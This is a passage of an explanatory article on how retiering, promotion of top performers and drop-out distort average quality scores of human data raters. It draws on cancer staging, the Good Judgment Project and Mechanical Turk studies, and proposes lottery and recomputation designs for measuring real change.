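| Generalists who leave | 500 | 72% | Generalist | – |

The average falls in both tiers, from 90% to 83.8% for specialists and from 77.7% to 76% for generalists, but the whole-team average rises from 79.3% to 83%. No tutor in the example got better or worse at the job, yet a manager could use the tier averages to argue that the reorganisation damaged quality, or the team average to argue that it improved quality.

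The June pause would have stopped new recruits from changing the specialist average, but it wouldn't have made that average comparable with the one from before September 2025.

### Changing the definition of an expert

A developer can cause the same effect by redefining the tiers. Stander and Stander, in *A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon*, point out that changing a group's definition is equivalent to moving its members. In the demotion example, the developer could keep all five raters in the same jobs and raise the minimum score for experts from 85 to 90. The expert average would still rise from 94 to 97, and the standard average from 75 to 79.3.

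Stander and Stander illustrate this with 3,147 breast cancer patients, whom an earlier study had classified under two successive editions of the same staging manual. The patients and their outcomes were identical in both columns:

| Stage | Five-year survival, old definitions | Five-year survival, new definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 12.6% |

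The new edition moved 323 of the 1,553 stage 2 patients to stage 3 because the cancer had reached at least four lymph nodes in the armpit. The figures imply that about 71% of these patients survived for five years, which is between the old averages for the two stages, so both averages rose. Twenty of the milder stage 4 cases also swapped places with 20 of the more severe stage 3 cases, and the stage 4 average fell. Weighting each stage by its number of patients gives overall survival of 72.8% under both editions.

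Redefining two neighbouring groups can raise one group's average and lower the other's. *Prognostic impact of stage reclassification and N2 subclassification*, a study of lung cancer, reports five-year survival of 88% for patients whom a newer edition of the staging system moved from stage IIB to the milder stage IIA, against 75% for those who had been in IIA all along. The patients who moved also outlived those who stayed in IIB, although that difference could have been chance. If that difference was real, the change raised average survival in IIA and lowered it in IIB. Similarly, if a developer promoted a standard rater who was already better than its average expert, the expert tier's average quality would rise and the standard tier's would fall.

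### Tiers that depend on the reported score

Tier averages can be especially misleading when the developer sorts raters by the same score it reports. If anyone who scores at least 85% in a quarter counts as an expert for that quarter, the expert average can never fall below 85%, however badly the raters do as a whole.

Take the five raters from the demotion example, and suppose that the score of each one falls by 4 points:

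| | Experts | Expert mean | Standard raters | Standard mean | Pool mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 88, 96, 98 | 94 | 70, 80 | 75 | 86.4 |
| Quarter 2 | 92, 94 | 93 | 66, 76, 84 | 75.3 | 82.4 |

The rater who fell from 88 to 84 dropped out of the expert tier, so the expert average fell by only 1 point and the standard average rose slightly, while the pool average fell by the full 4 points. To avoid this, the developer can assign tiers with a separate test and keep them fixed while measuring the trend. Luck on that test will still affect how newly promoted raters' scores change afterwards.

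Better testing can also raise tier averages. Suppose a developer starts checking each expert on 200 gold items instead of 20. The longer test will catch more people who had passed by luck, and many of them will be weaker than the average expert but stronger than the average standard rater. Demoting them to the standard tier raises both averages, so the longer test appears to have improved the work.

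*What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* describes the same problem in a lung cancer surgery standard for how thoroughly surgeons examine lymph nodes. A more thorough search finds cancer in nodes that would otherwise have seemed clear, which moves those patients into a worse stage. This raises survival rates in both stages without helping anyone, and researchers can mistake it for evidence that the standard works. Moving patients between stages doesn't change survival across all patients, so it matters that large recent studies of early-stage disease have not found an overall benefit.

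Even a randomized trial can give misleading results if the treatment affects how doctors classify patients. Testa and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors stage the treated patients more accurately than the controls. More of the controls then have undetected disease that should put them in a higher stage, so the treated patients do better than the controls within each stage even if the treatment is useless.

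A developer could make this mistake when it tests a training course. Suppose it assigns raters to the course at random. Those who take it sit a final exam that decides their tier, while the others keep their old tiers. The exam moves some weak experts down, so both tiers could score higher among the trained raters than among the untrained ones, even if nobody learned anything. The developer should compare everyone it assigned to the course with everyone it didn't, regardless of tier.

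### When retiering improves the data

Moving raters can also bring a real improvement if it changes which tasks they do. Testa and colleagues make a similar point about cancer. Finding hidden disease doesn't prolong life by itself, but it can if the patient then gets an effective treatment they would otherwise have missed. The paper gives colon cancer and germ cell tumours as examples.

Suppose a programmer and a nurse each do an even mix of coding and medical tasks. The programmer scores 95% on coding and 75% on medicine, and the nurse scores the reverse, so each averages 85%. If the developer makes both of them specialists and sends the programmer only coding tasks and the nurse only medical tasks, the average rises to 95%.

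The data is much better, but neither rater has learned anything. Following the same two people over time would not reveal this, because each one's score rose by 10 points. The developer would have to compare each person's scores on the same kind of task. The programmer, for example, still gets 95% on coding. The developer should also hold the mix of tasks constant when it calculates the gain. Otherwise, it could raise the average just by moving weak experts to easier work and leaving the hard work undone.

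xAI may have wanted this from its specialists, which is reasonable because an accountant is probably a better judge of Grok's tax advice than a generalist who reviewed videos the week before. To show that the change worked, xAI would need to compare raters' accuracy on a fixed set of tax questions under the old and new assignments. A higher average for a new finance tier wouldn't be enough.

A developer also shouldn't keep poor tiers just to preserve a trend line. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* found that a new staging system reclassified 11.9% of patients and artificially changed measured survival in the early stages. But the new system was also better than the old one at predicting how long patients would live.

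### Recomputing old periods under the new tiers

The developer can correct this by applying the new tiers to the old records. In the demotion example, the first quarter would be recalculated as if the rater who scored 88 had already been in the standard tier. The expert average would then be 97 in both quarters and the standard average 79.3 in both, so the apparent improvement would disappear. If the averages still differ, something other than the tier change is responsible, perhaps a change in the raters themselves, in their tasks or in who left and joined.

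The comparison works just as well if you apply the old tiers to the new quarter, as long as you use the same rule for both periods. Feinstein and colleagues could not scan patients from the 1950s with equipment from the 1970s, so they classified patients by symptoms, which doctors had recorded for both groups.

Developers may face the same obstacle. If a new tier depends on a new test, as at xAI, the developer can't tell which tier raters who left before the test would have been in. It can apply current raters' new tiers to their past work, but this leaves out everyone who has left. A developer that plans ahead can calculate averages under both the old and new tiers for at least one quarter around the change, which shows how much of the jump comes from the new tiers alone.

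The pool average is a quicker check. If both tiers' averages rise while the pool average stays flat, and nobody has joined or left, retiering is the likely explanation. The check is much less useful in a case like xAI's, where hundreds of people left during the same week, because the pool average changes too.

A buyer that receives only tier averages from its vendor might try to correct them with a formula. Stander and Stander propose one based on the share of each old group that ends up in each new group. In the breast cancer data, 79% of the old stage 2 patients stayed in stage 2 and 21% moved to stage 3, so their method adds 79% of the new stage 2 survival rate to 21% of the new stage 3 rate and compares the sum with the old stage 2 rate.

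This correction is unreliable when it uses group averages. It should find no change when applied to the same patients under the two editions, but it gives a fall of 2.4 points in stage 2 and a rise of 6.7 points in stage 3. The formula errs because it treats the patients who moved as typical of stage 3, when they were healthier. Stander and Stander also show a version that tracks each individual, which correctly gives zero. But a vendor with individual records doesn't need the formula, because it can recompute the old averages and send those to the buyer.

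## Promoting the best performers

Developers usually promote the raters with the highest recent scores, which lowers the average score of the pool they leave. The promoted raters' own scores also tend to fall, because their earlier scores were partly luck. But promotion may also make them better at the job by giving them stronger colleagues, higher pay or more interesting tasks. This improvement can offset the fall in their scores, so that promotion seems to have had no effect.

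### What promotion does to the averages

Take a pool whose scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure each score in standard deviations from the pool's mean. If the developer promotes the top fraction $p$ of raters, the promoted group's average is

$$M_{\text{top}} = \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

where $z$ is the cut-off score and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve at that point. The cut-off for the top 2% is 2.05, where the curve has a height of 0.0484, so the promoted raters average 0.0484 / 0.02 = 2.42.

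The whole pool averages zero, so the remaining raters must balance the promoted ones:

$$M_{\text{rest}} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\, M_{\text{top}}$$

The top 2% of raters average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, so removing them lowers the average of the rest by 0.02/0.98 × 2.42 = 0.05 standard deviations. The top 20% score above 0.84 and average 1.40, so removing them lowers the average of the rest by 0.2/0.8 × 1.40 = 0.35. If an expert tier already exists, promoting raters into it can lower both tiers' averages (the Will Rogers effect).

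These figures assume that scores are pure skill, so that everyone would get the same score again. Real scores also contain luck, which here means anything that doesn't carry over to the next period, such as an easy batch of tasks. Write a rater's two scores as

$$x_1 = s + e_1, \qquad x_2 = s + e_2$$

where $s$ is skill and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are luck. If luck in one period has nothing to do with skill or with luck in the other, the correlation $r$ between the two scores equals the share of their variance that comes from skill. The expected second score is then

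$$E[x_2 \mid x_1] = r\,x_1$$

This is regression to the mean. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, a figure from Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*. With that correlation, a top-2% group that averaged 2.42 standard deviations above the mean should average 0.65 × 2.42 = 1.57 the following year, because the other 0.85 was luck.

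The people who remain were, on average, slightly unlucky, so their scores should rise a little the following year. With the same correlation, their average that year is 0.03 below the old mean if the top 2% leave and 0.23 below it if the top 20% leave.

The same thing happens with gold items. Suppose raters' true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each rater answers 100 gold items a quarter. Chance alone then spreads the scores by about 4 points. The standard deviation of the measured scores is √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 points, and $r$ is 25/41, or 0.61. The developer promotes the top fifth, and nobody's true accuracy changes:

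| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted raters | 89.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyone else | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| All raters | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The standard tier's average falls from 80% to 78.6% because the first figure still includes the raters who were later promoted. Tracking the same people over time would also mislead. It would show the promoted raters getting worse by 3.5 points and everyone else improving by almost a point, when neither happened.

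With a longer test of 400 gold items per rater, $r$ rises to 0.86, and the promoted fifth score 87.5% in the first quarter and 86.5% in the second. Their first-quarter score is lower than that of the group promoted on the short test, but they are better raters because fewer of them were promoted by luck.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best-documented case of promoting top performers comes from a forecasting tournament. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid university groups to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after the second year (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

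Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years of the tournament in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Year 1 began in September 2011 with 2,246 people. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150 regardless of accuracy, and leaderboards showed the best scores.

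Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date. The project scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = \sum_k (f_k - o_k)^2$$

Here $f_k$ is the probability given to outcome $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The project averaged each person's scores over the days a question was open, then over questions, which rewarded people who reached the right answer early.

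The researchers randomly assigned people to one of twelve conditions, which combined three kinds of training (none, scenario training or probability training) with four ways of working (alone, alone but seeing the crowd's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market). After Year 1 they took the five best performers from each condition and put these 60 people in five elite teams of 12. They called the members superforecasters and described them as the top 2%, although 60 is closer to 3% of the people who started.

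Year 2 began in June 2012 with 1,648 people, and 86% of participants were returnees. The researchers kept only the most effective conditions and randomly reassigned most people whose conditions had ended. The average Brier scores for Year 2, for questions open at least a month, were as follows:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
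| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The superforecasters were well ahead of the trained teams from the first week, so their lead didn't come only from updating their forecasts as news came in. They did update far more often, making 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. They also answered more questions, 95 on average against 61.

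The trained teams should have scored slightly worse in Year 2 because they had lost their best members. Their first-week score worsened from 0.35 to 0.40, but their last-week score improved from 0.19 to 0.16. Year 2 had different questions, and the expected loss of 0.03 standard deviations is far too small to detect among changes of this size.

### Did the superforecasters regress?

Before the promotion, the project informally asked experts what to expect. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that some experts predicted the lucky "supers" would soon regress toward the mean, while others expected them to thrive because past performance and intelligence predict future performance. After Year 2, the researchers wrote that the superforecasters had not regressed. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*,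 Mellers and colleagues (2015) reported the same result for two years in a row.

The project treated this as a test of luck against skill. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the superforecasters should fall back if accuracy was mostly luck, and stay ahead or even improve if it was mostly skill. But the researchers changed the superforecasters' working conditions at the same time as the superforecasters lost the benefit of their earlier luck. If a group's accuracy fell by 0.85 standard deviations because it was no longer lucky, but rose by as much because of its new teams, it would also seem not to have regressed.

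The scores in the 2014 paper can't settle the matter, because its table and charts show the superforecasters only in Year 2. A full comparison of Brier scores would be difficult anyway. With five people from each condition, 15 of the 60 came from prediction markets, and Mellers, Stone and colleagues note in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that individual Brier scores cannot be computed for market traders.

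The project also did not hold back any top performers at random as a control group. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) instead uses regression discontinuity, comparing forecasters who had just qualified for an elite team with those who had just missed out. Scores near the cut-off differed so little that which side a forecaster fell on was close to chance. The analysis counts everyone who was invited, including those who declined, to avoid favouring the most motivated people. An invitation raised Year 2 accuracy by 0.265 on a standardised scale, with a standard error of 0.035.

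That is a large effect. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, individual forecasters' two-year averages on a similar scale had a standard deviation of 0.29. The effect of the invitation was therefore about 0.9 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.8 after allowing for the wider spread of single-year scores. The expected regression was 0.85, so the two would almost cancel out. This comparison is rough, because the 0.265 applies to people near the cut-off and the 0.29 comes from a sample that excluded the superforecasters. But the benefit of joining an elite team was clearly large enough to hide most of an ordinary regression.

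Some of that benefit may have come from teamwork and training rather than elite status. Every superforecaster worked in a team and had training, while some of the near-misses worked alone or had no training. The correlations in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* imply that ordinary teamwork was associated with an improvement of about 0.17 on the standardised scale, and probability training with one of about 0.10. If the near-misses were evenly divided among the Year 2 conditions, these two advantages could account for about half of the 0.265.

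Retention among the superforecasters also suggests that the elite teams helped. Kokotajlo, drawing on *Superforecasting*, reports "some regression to the mean" but says about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and treats this as proof that their success wasn't mostly luck. However, if scores are normally distributed and the correlation between years is 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% should be in the top 2% again. Skill alone would produce 70% only if the correlation were about 0.95. A boost of 0.9 standard deviations from the elite teams would also raise 27% to 70%, provided the score needed to qualify stayed the same. If the superforecasters were competing with each other for a fixed number of places, that score would rise and the boost would have to be larger. The calculation also assumes that keeping the status meant ranking in the top 2% again.

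Forecasters outside the elite teams seem to have regressed. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* followed 743 people who took part in both years. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters and tracked both groups over the remaining 174 questions. The groups stayed 0.54 apart on the standardised scale for two years, which is good evidence of lasting skill. But if early scores were roughly normal, the groups began about 3.2 standard deviations apart. A difference of 0.54 is only about 1.9 standard deviations, so around two fifths of the gap had disappeared. That is slightly more regression than a correlation of 0.65 implies, which is unsurprising because the forecasters were chosen on an average of just 15 answers each.

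The most likely explanation is that the superforecasters also regressed toward the mean, but their new conditions offset the decline. The 2015 paper gives a similar account, attributing their success to their cognitive abilities, forecasting skills, motivation and enriched environment, and concluding that they were "partly discovered and partly created". The paper is also right that forecasting accuracy is far from mostly luck. Even after the full expected regression, the group would average 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, or about the level of the top 6%.

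The phrase "no regression" could still mislead a developer copying the method into giving its top raters a new title, leaving them working alone as before, and expecting their scores to hold. The title itself might help, but the project didn't test this, and Tetlock and colleagues say it is an open question how well the superforecasters would have done without the label. Superforecaster teams did work differently from others. Their members were more likely to share relevant news and ask teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

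### Scores measured against a changing pool

Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so someone could get a better Brier score by picking easy ones. To prevent this, Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores on each question:

$$z_{iq} = \frac{B_{iq} - \bar{B}_q}{SD_q}$$

Here $B_{iq}$ is person $i$'s score on question $q$, and $\bar{B}_q$ and $SD_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of everyone's scores on it. Standardising removes most of the difference in difficulty between questions. But a standardised score depends on who else answered, so it can change when the pool changes.

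Suppose a developer promotes the top 20% of its raters and from then on standardises everyone's scores against the raters who remain in the standard tier. Assume also that scores reflect only skill and that nobody's skill changes. Before the promotion, the promoted raters averaged 1.40 standard deviations above the mean of the whole pool. The remaining raters average 0.35 below that mean, with a smaller standard deviation of 0.76. Measured against them, the promoted raters average (1.40 + 0.35) / 0.76, or about 2.3, so they appear to have improved greatly since their promotion.

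The developer could make the opposite mistake by standardising within each tier. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, define the standardised score relative to other forecasters in the same experimental condition, which makes sense for comparing people who work in the same way. Applied to an expert tier, this method would give the experts an average of zero however good they were, so the promoted raters' average would appear to fall from 1.40 to zero.

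Taking the superforecasters out of the comparison group would have had a much smaller effect, because there were so few of them. Even if scores reflected only skill, it would have raised their average only from 2.42 to about 2.6. Turnover in the rest of the pool could have mattered more. If the 86% applies to all 1,648 people in Year 2, about 1,400 of the 2,246 who started Year 1 came back, so more than a third did not. If the less accurate people left, the superforecasters faced stronger competition in Year 2, and their standardised scores understate how well they did. If the more accurate people left, the scores overstate how well they did.

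Over longer periods, the membership of the superforecaster group changed. *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), published by the project's commercial successor, Good Judgment, compares superforecasters with a large group of other online forecasters over six years. Its superforecasters include many from the original cohort and others whom the company identified later. Their combined record can show that the company keeps finding good forecasters, but not whether any individual forecaster stayed good.

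A developer can avoid these problems by choosing a reference group before the promotion and then using that group's mean and standard deviation for both tiers, as long as the group keeps answering the same gold items. The developer could also use a statistical model that estimates each rater's skill and each item's difficulty separately.

### Choosing whom to promote

When top performers are selected more reliably, luck accounts for less of their lead, so their scores fall less afterwards. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that organisers with enough resources copy the Good Judgment Project by starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and picking the top 2%. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* measured how consistently people performed across two years of questions and found a reliability of 0.88, where 1 would mean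 no luck. The standard formula for shortening a test implies a reliability of about 0.79 for half as many questions. That is higher than the reported year-to-year correlation of 0.65, perhaps because people changed between years. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* suggests that some volunteers cut back because of fatigue or changes in their lives. Asking more questions can't remove that kind of variation, so a developer should expect some regression even from raters it has tested thoroughly.

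Few developers have thousands of raters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* notes that studies with fewer forecasters may need a lower threshold for elite status. In a pool of 100 raters, the top 2% is two people, so a developer that needs a team of 20 must promote a fifth of the pool. Those 20 will be less exceptional than the top 2%, and promoting them will lower the average of the remaining raters by up to 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for promoting only the top 2%.

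A developer who can't run a long test can combine accuracy with other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort these into five categories, roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, closeness to other people's forecasts, behaviour on the platform, psychological test results, and expertise such as qualifications or subject knowledge. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the number of predictions per question, a measure of behaviour, had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, compared with 0.22 for a combined measure of intelligence. A model that used behaviour, test results and working conditions reached 0.64.

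These figures are correlations, and a developer that promotes raters for a behaviour may get more of that behaviour without more of the skill. Raters who learn that frequent revisions lead to promotion can easily make needless ones. Test results and qualifications are harder to inflate, though they are weaker predictors.

High rankings may also fail to carry over to a new setting. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions that the top forecasters in the CSET Foretell tournament were "not uniformly good", and that a team including one of the paper's authors had a far better relative score. One team's result is weak evidence, but developers often promote raters into work they haven't done before, so it would be sensible to try them on the new tasks first.

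### Designing a promotion so that its effect can be measured

The most reliable way to measure the effect of a promotion is to assign some places by lottery. Suppose a developer has 30 expert places. It promotes the 10 highest scorers outright, then fills the other 20 at random from the 40 raters ranked 11th to 50th. The lottery's winners and losers had the same luck on average before the draw, so both groups' scores should regress by the same amount. Any difference beyond chance in the next quarter comes from the promotion.

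The lottery lowers quality only slightly because raters near the cut-off are similar. In the gold-item example, two raters whose measured scores differ by 2 points differ in expected accuracy by only 1.2 points. The developer should compare all 20 winners with all 20 losers, even if some winners turn the job down. Otherwise it would be comparing winners who wanted the job with a group of losers that includes some who would have turned it down.

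Its main weakness is the small sample. With 20 raters on each side and 100 gold items per rater, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so one draw could easily miss a real gain of 3 points. The developer could give these 40 raters more gold items or combine the results of several rounds. Even then, the result applies to raters near the cut-off, and the very best raters might gain more or less.

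If managers won't accept a lottery, the developer can follow Horowitz and colleagues and compare near-misses with those who barely qualified. This requires a fixed promotion rule and a record of everyone's score at the time of the decision. If supervisors can promote a favourite who fell short, the two groups will differ in ways that the scores don't capture. The developer should also keep measuring the near-misses after the others are promoted. Horowitz and colleagues included only people who answered at least 30 questions in Year 2. Superforecasters answered many more questions than others, so this minimum may have excluded more of the less active near-misses. The true effect could then be larger than 0.265.

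A developer that has already decided to promote everyone above the line can still separate luck from the effect of the new job by testing the promoted raters again before they start. It selects them on one set of 100 gold items and uses their scores on a second set of 100 as the baseline. In the earlier example, the promoted fifth would score 89% on the first set and about 85.5% on the second. If they still score 85.5% a quarter later, the promotion has made no visible difference, but a comparison with the original 89% would suggest that it made them worse at rating. The developer should also give the second set to the unpromoted raters to check whether everyone's scores are drifting.

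Promotion usually combines a title, more money, new colleagues and different tasks, and a developer may want to know which of these is worth paying for. It could give all the lottery winners the title and the pay rise, but put only half of them in a team. Comparing the two halves would show what the team adds, though with only 10 raters in each half, this would take many rounds.

All of these comparisons require both tiers to answer some of the same gold items under the same conditions. Experts often get harder tasks, so their raw scores could fall even as they improve. If experts can discuss the gold items with their team while standard raters answer alone, the experts' scores will partly measure the team. That is fine if the developer will always use the experts as a team, but if it will later ask them to judge answers individually, it should test them that way too.

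## Removal, drop-out and survivorship

Raters leave a pool when the developer dismisses them, when they get bored or find better work, or when they decide the pay is too low. If weaker raters leave sooner than stronger ones, the pool's average quality rises even if nobody improves. Survivorship bias comes from observing only the raters who remained. It can give a developer the wrong trend or the wrong starting level, depending on how past averages are calculated.

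### Two errors from the same departures

In a hypothetical pool of 80 raters who all do the same amount of work, 40 always score 90% on gold items and 40 always score 70%. After each block of tasks, half of the remaining weaker raters quit, and the developer hires nobody.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters at 90% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Raters at 70% | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Average of everyone working | 80% | 83.3% | 86% |
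| Average of the 50 raters still present in block 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The pool's average score rose by 6 points as raters left, although no rater got better. The 30 who left made up 37.5% of the original pool and scored on average 16 points below the 50 who stayed, so losing them raised the average by 37.5% of 16 points.

The developer could instead look up the old scores of the 50 current raters. This is easy to do by accident, for example when a dashboard matches past scores to a list of active accounts. These raters averaged 86% in every block, so the developer correctly concludes that nobody improved. But it also concludes that the block 1 pool was 86% accurate, when it was only 80% accurate. Anyone deciding whether to reuse the block 1 data would underestimate its errors.

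With this method, the figure for a past block also keeps changing. After block 2, the dashboard would have shown 83.3% for block 1, because 60 raters were still active. After block 3, it shows 86%. A developer that keeps its old reports can check whether past figures have risen.

The current raters' history shows the right trend here only because no rater's score changes. Suppose instead that 80 raters all start at 85%. Forty of them tire of the work, fall to 75% in the second block and quit before the third. The pool average goes from 85% to 80% and back to 85%, but the history of the 40 remaining raters is flat at 85%. A developer that looks only at that history will miss the decline in the 40 who quit.

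People who leave early can also be different from the start. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) analysed Reddit posts from 2007 to 2014. Users who stayed longer were more active from the beginning than those who left earlier, and made more and shorter comments. An average over long-standing users would therefore misdescribe any year's newcomers, even in their first weeks.

### A study of long-serving crowd workers

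Whether turnover dominates a real trend depends partly on how much individual raters change. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) measured this on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do small online tasks for small payments. The study used three large datasets in which workers described parts of an image, wrote questions and answers about it, or checked other workers' questions and answers.

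| | Descriptions | Questions and answers | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of project | 9 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Workers | 2,674 | 2,179 | 3,913 |
| Share of work done by the busiest 20% | 91.8% | 90.9% | 88.9% |
| Workers with at least 100 tasks | 657 | 128 | 177 |
| Their average accuracy at the start | 97.9% | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| Their average accuracy at the end | 96.6% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
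| Average change per worker, up or down | 3.3 points | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |

Each task took three or four minutes, so 100 tasks meant five to seven hours of work. A description or answer counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it approved it. The researchers scored the checkers on how often they voted with the majority. The researchers also judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%.

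The long-serving workers' average accuracy changed by only about a point in each dataset, falling in two and rising in one. Among people who wrote at least 200 sets of questions and answers, the first five sets predicted accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for guessing that everyone would perform at the group average.

Practice made the checkers about 25% faster but barely more accurate. The writers became more repetitive, and the share of distinct word pairs in their questions and answers fell from 60.7% to 54.0%. A few workers ended up writing stock sentences that were true of almost any image, and their accuracy scores did not reflect this drop in quality.

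### The threshold experiment

Workers might have been consistent only because they had learned how much effort it took to get paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 workers complete tasks of 58 yes-or-no questions about images. Three questions in each task were attention checks, gold items with obvious answers. A worker's rating was the percentage of their last 30 checks that they had answered correctly.

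The researchers randomly assigned each worker a minimum rating of 70% or 96%. Only half of the workers could see their rating and the minimum. If a worker's rating was below the minimum, the researchers rejected the task unless all three of its checks were right.

| Minimum rating | Visible to workers? | Workers | Tasks completed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 300 | 3,209 | 93.6% |
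| 70% | No | 300 | 3,125 | 93.3% |
| 96% | Yes | 267 | 2,702 | 95.2% |
| 96% | No | 267 | 2,630 | 94.2% |

Neither the minimum nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but they did affect how long people stayed. In the group that could see the 96% minimum, 200 of the 267 workers stopped after their rating fell below it. In the group that could see the 70% minimum, almost everyone continued after falling below it, and many brought their rating back above 96%.

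These 200 departures overstate the effect of the strict minimum, because most people would have left soon anyway. Fewer than 10% of the experiment's workers reached their 50th task. The two groups with the strict minimum also completed about the same number of tasks, so the people who stayed in the visible group presumably did more tasks each.

Many of the 200 may also have been ordinary workers who were unlucky. A minimum accuracy of 96% allows only one mistake in 30 checks. A worker who is right 94% of the time, which was about average, has a 54% chance of making at least two mistakes in 30 checks. Even a worker who is right 98% of the time has a 12% chance.

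This could explain why the strict group's average was only slightly higher. The accuracy comparison covered people who did more than five tasks, so it left out some who had already quit. Extra effort and the departure of weaker workers would both have raised the strict group's average. Among workers who could see the minimum, the difference was 1.6 points, so probably neither effect was large.

### What stable individuals imply for a pool

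If individuals barely change, turnover can easily affect the pool average more than learning or fatigue does. The largest average change among the long-serving workers was 1.3 points, far less than the 6 points that drop-out produced in the 80-rater example. A developer that sees a 6-point jump on similar work should first look for a change in its raters, its tasks or its scoring.

However, requiring workers to complete 100 tasks is itself a survivorship filter. It kept 25% of the people who wrote descriptions, 6% of those who wrote questions and 5% of the checkers. Someone who got tired after 60 tasks, became careless and left would not appear in the results. Hata and colleagues suggest that workers may avoid fatigue by taking breaks or quitting when they feel tired.

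The study therefore shows that people who chose to continue stayed accurate, but not that the others would have done so if they had continued. This matters to a developer that offers bonuses for staying, because the bonuses may retain people who would otherwise have left when their accuracy began to fall.

In *Recurring Turking*, Turner, Eberz and Martinovic (2021) paid MTurk workers to do a four-minute phone task every day for 31 days, and cited the earlier study's results as a reason to be confident that quality would not decline. Their confidence was reasonable for such a short task, but they had designed the payments and reminders to keep people who might otherwise have left.

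### Other evidence from crowdsourcing

Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, also found that individuals' attentiveness was stable. They gave 359 MTurk workers a set of questionnaires and invited them back about six weeks later. Among the 151 who returned, scores on five attention checks correlated at 0.82 between the two sessions.

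The workers who returned were no more attentive than those who didn't. The correlation between returning and the first attention score was close to zero (−0.06). Pay made much more difference, with 18% of the worst-paid group returning compared with 70% of the best-paid. If raters leave over pay, a pool can lose more than half of its members with little change in their average attentiveness.

In other cases, drop-out seems to depend on quality. Chandler, Litman and Robinson, in *Using Mechanical Turk to Collect Longitudinal Data*, analysed 176 follow-up tasks with 34,766 participants. Retention was about 6% higher when a task required workers to have a 95% approval rating, meaning that earlier clients had accepted at least 95% of their tasks. Developers can't assume either pattern, so they have to compare the earlier scores of raters who left with those of raters who stayed.

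A pool's quality can also fall when its membership changes, even if no individual rater gets worse. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) had MTurk workers judge statements about COVID-19, and repeated the task monthly from May to August 2020 with 100 new workers each time. The first two groups agreed with professional fact-checkers clearly more often than the last two. The groups had similar backgrounds, so they may have differed in ways that the background questionnaire missed, or the statements may have become harder to judge as the news changed.

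Each of those averages covers a minority of the people who started. On average, 31% finished the task, 50% gave up and 19% failed the quality checks. In July the failure rate was 26%. A stricter check would have removed more people and might have made the July group look better, even if the people arriving that month were worse.

Serious problems have appeared in MTurk's pool since the study of long-serving workers. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* dates them to 2018. In 2024, Shimoni and Axelrod tested more than 1,300 participants for *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (2025). Workers with an approval rating of at least 95% failed many attention checks, and so did workers recruited without any requirement. In a pilot, the strictest set of checks excluded 80–85% of both groups, but almost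 none of the "master" workers, whom MTurk itself selects and monitors.

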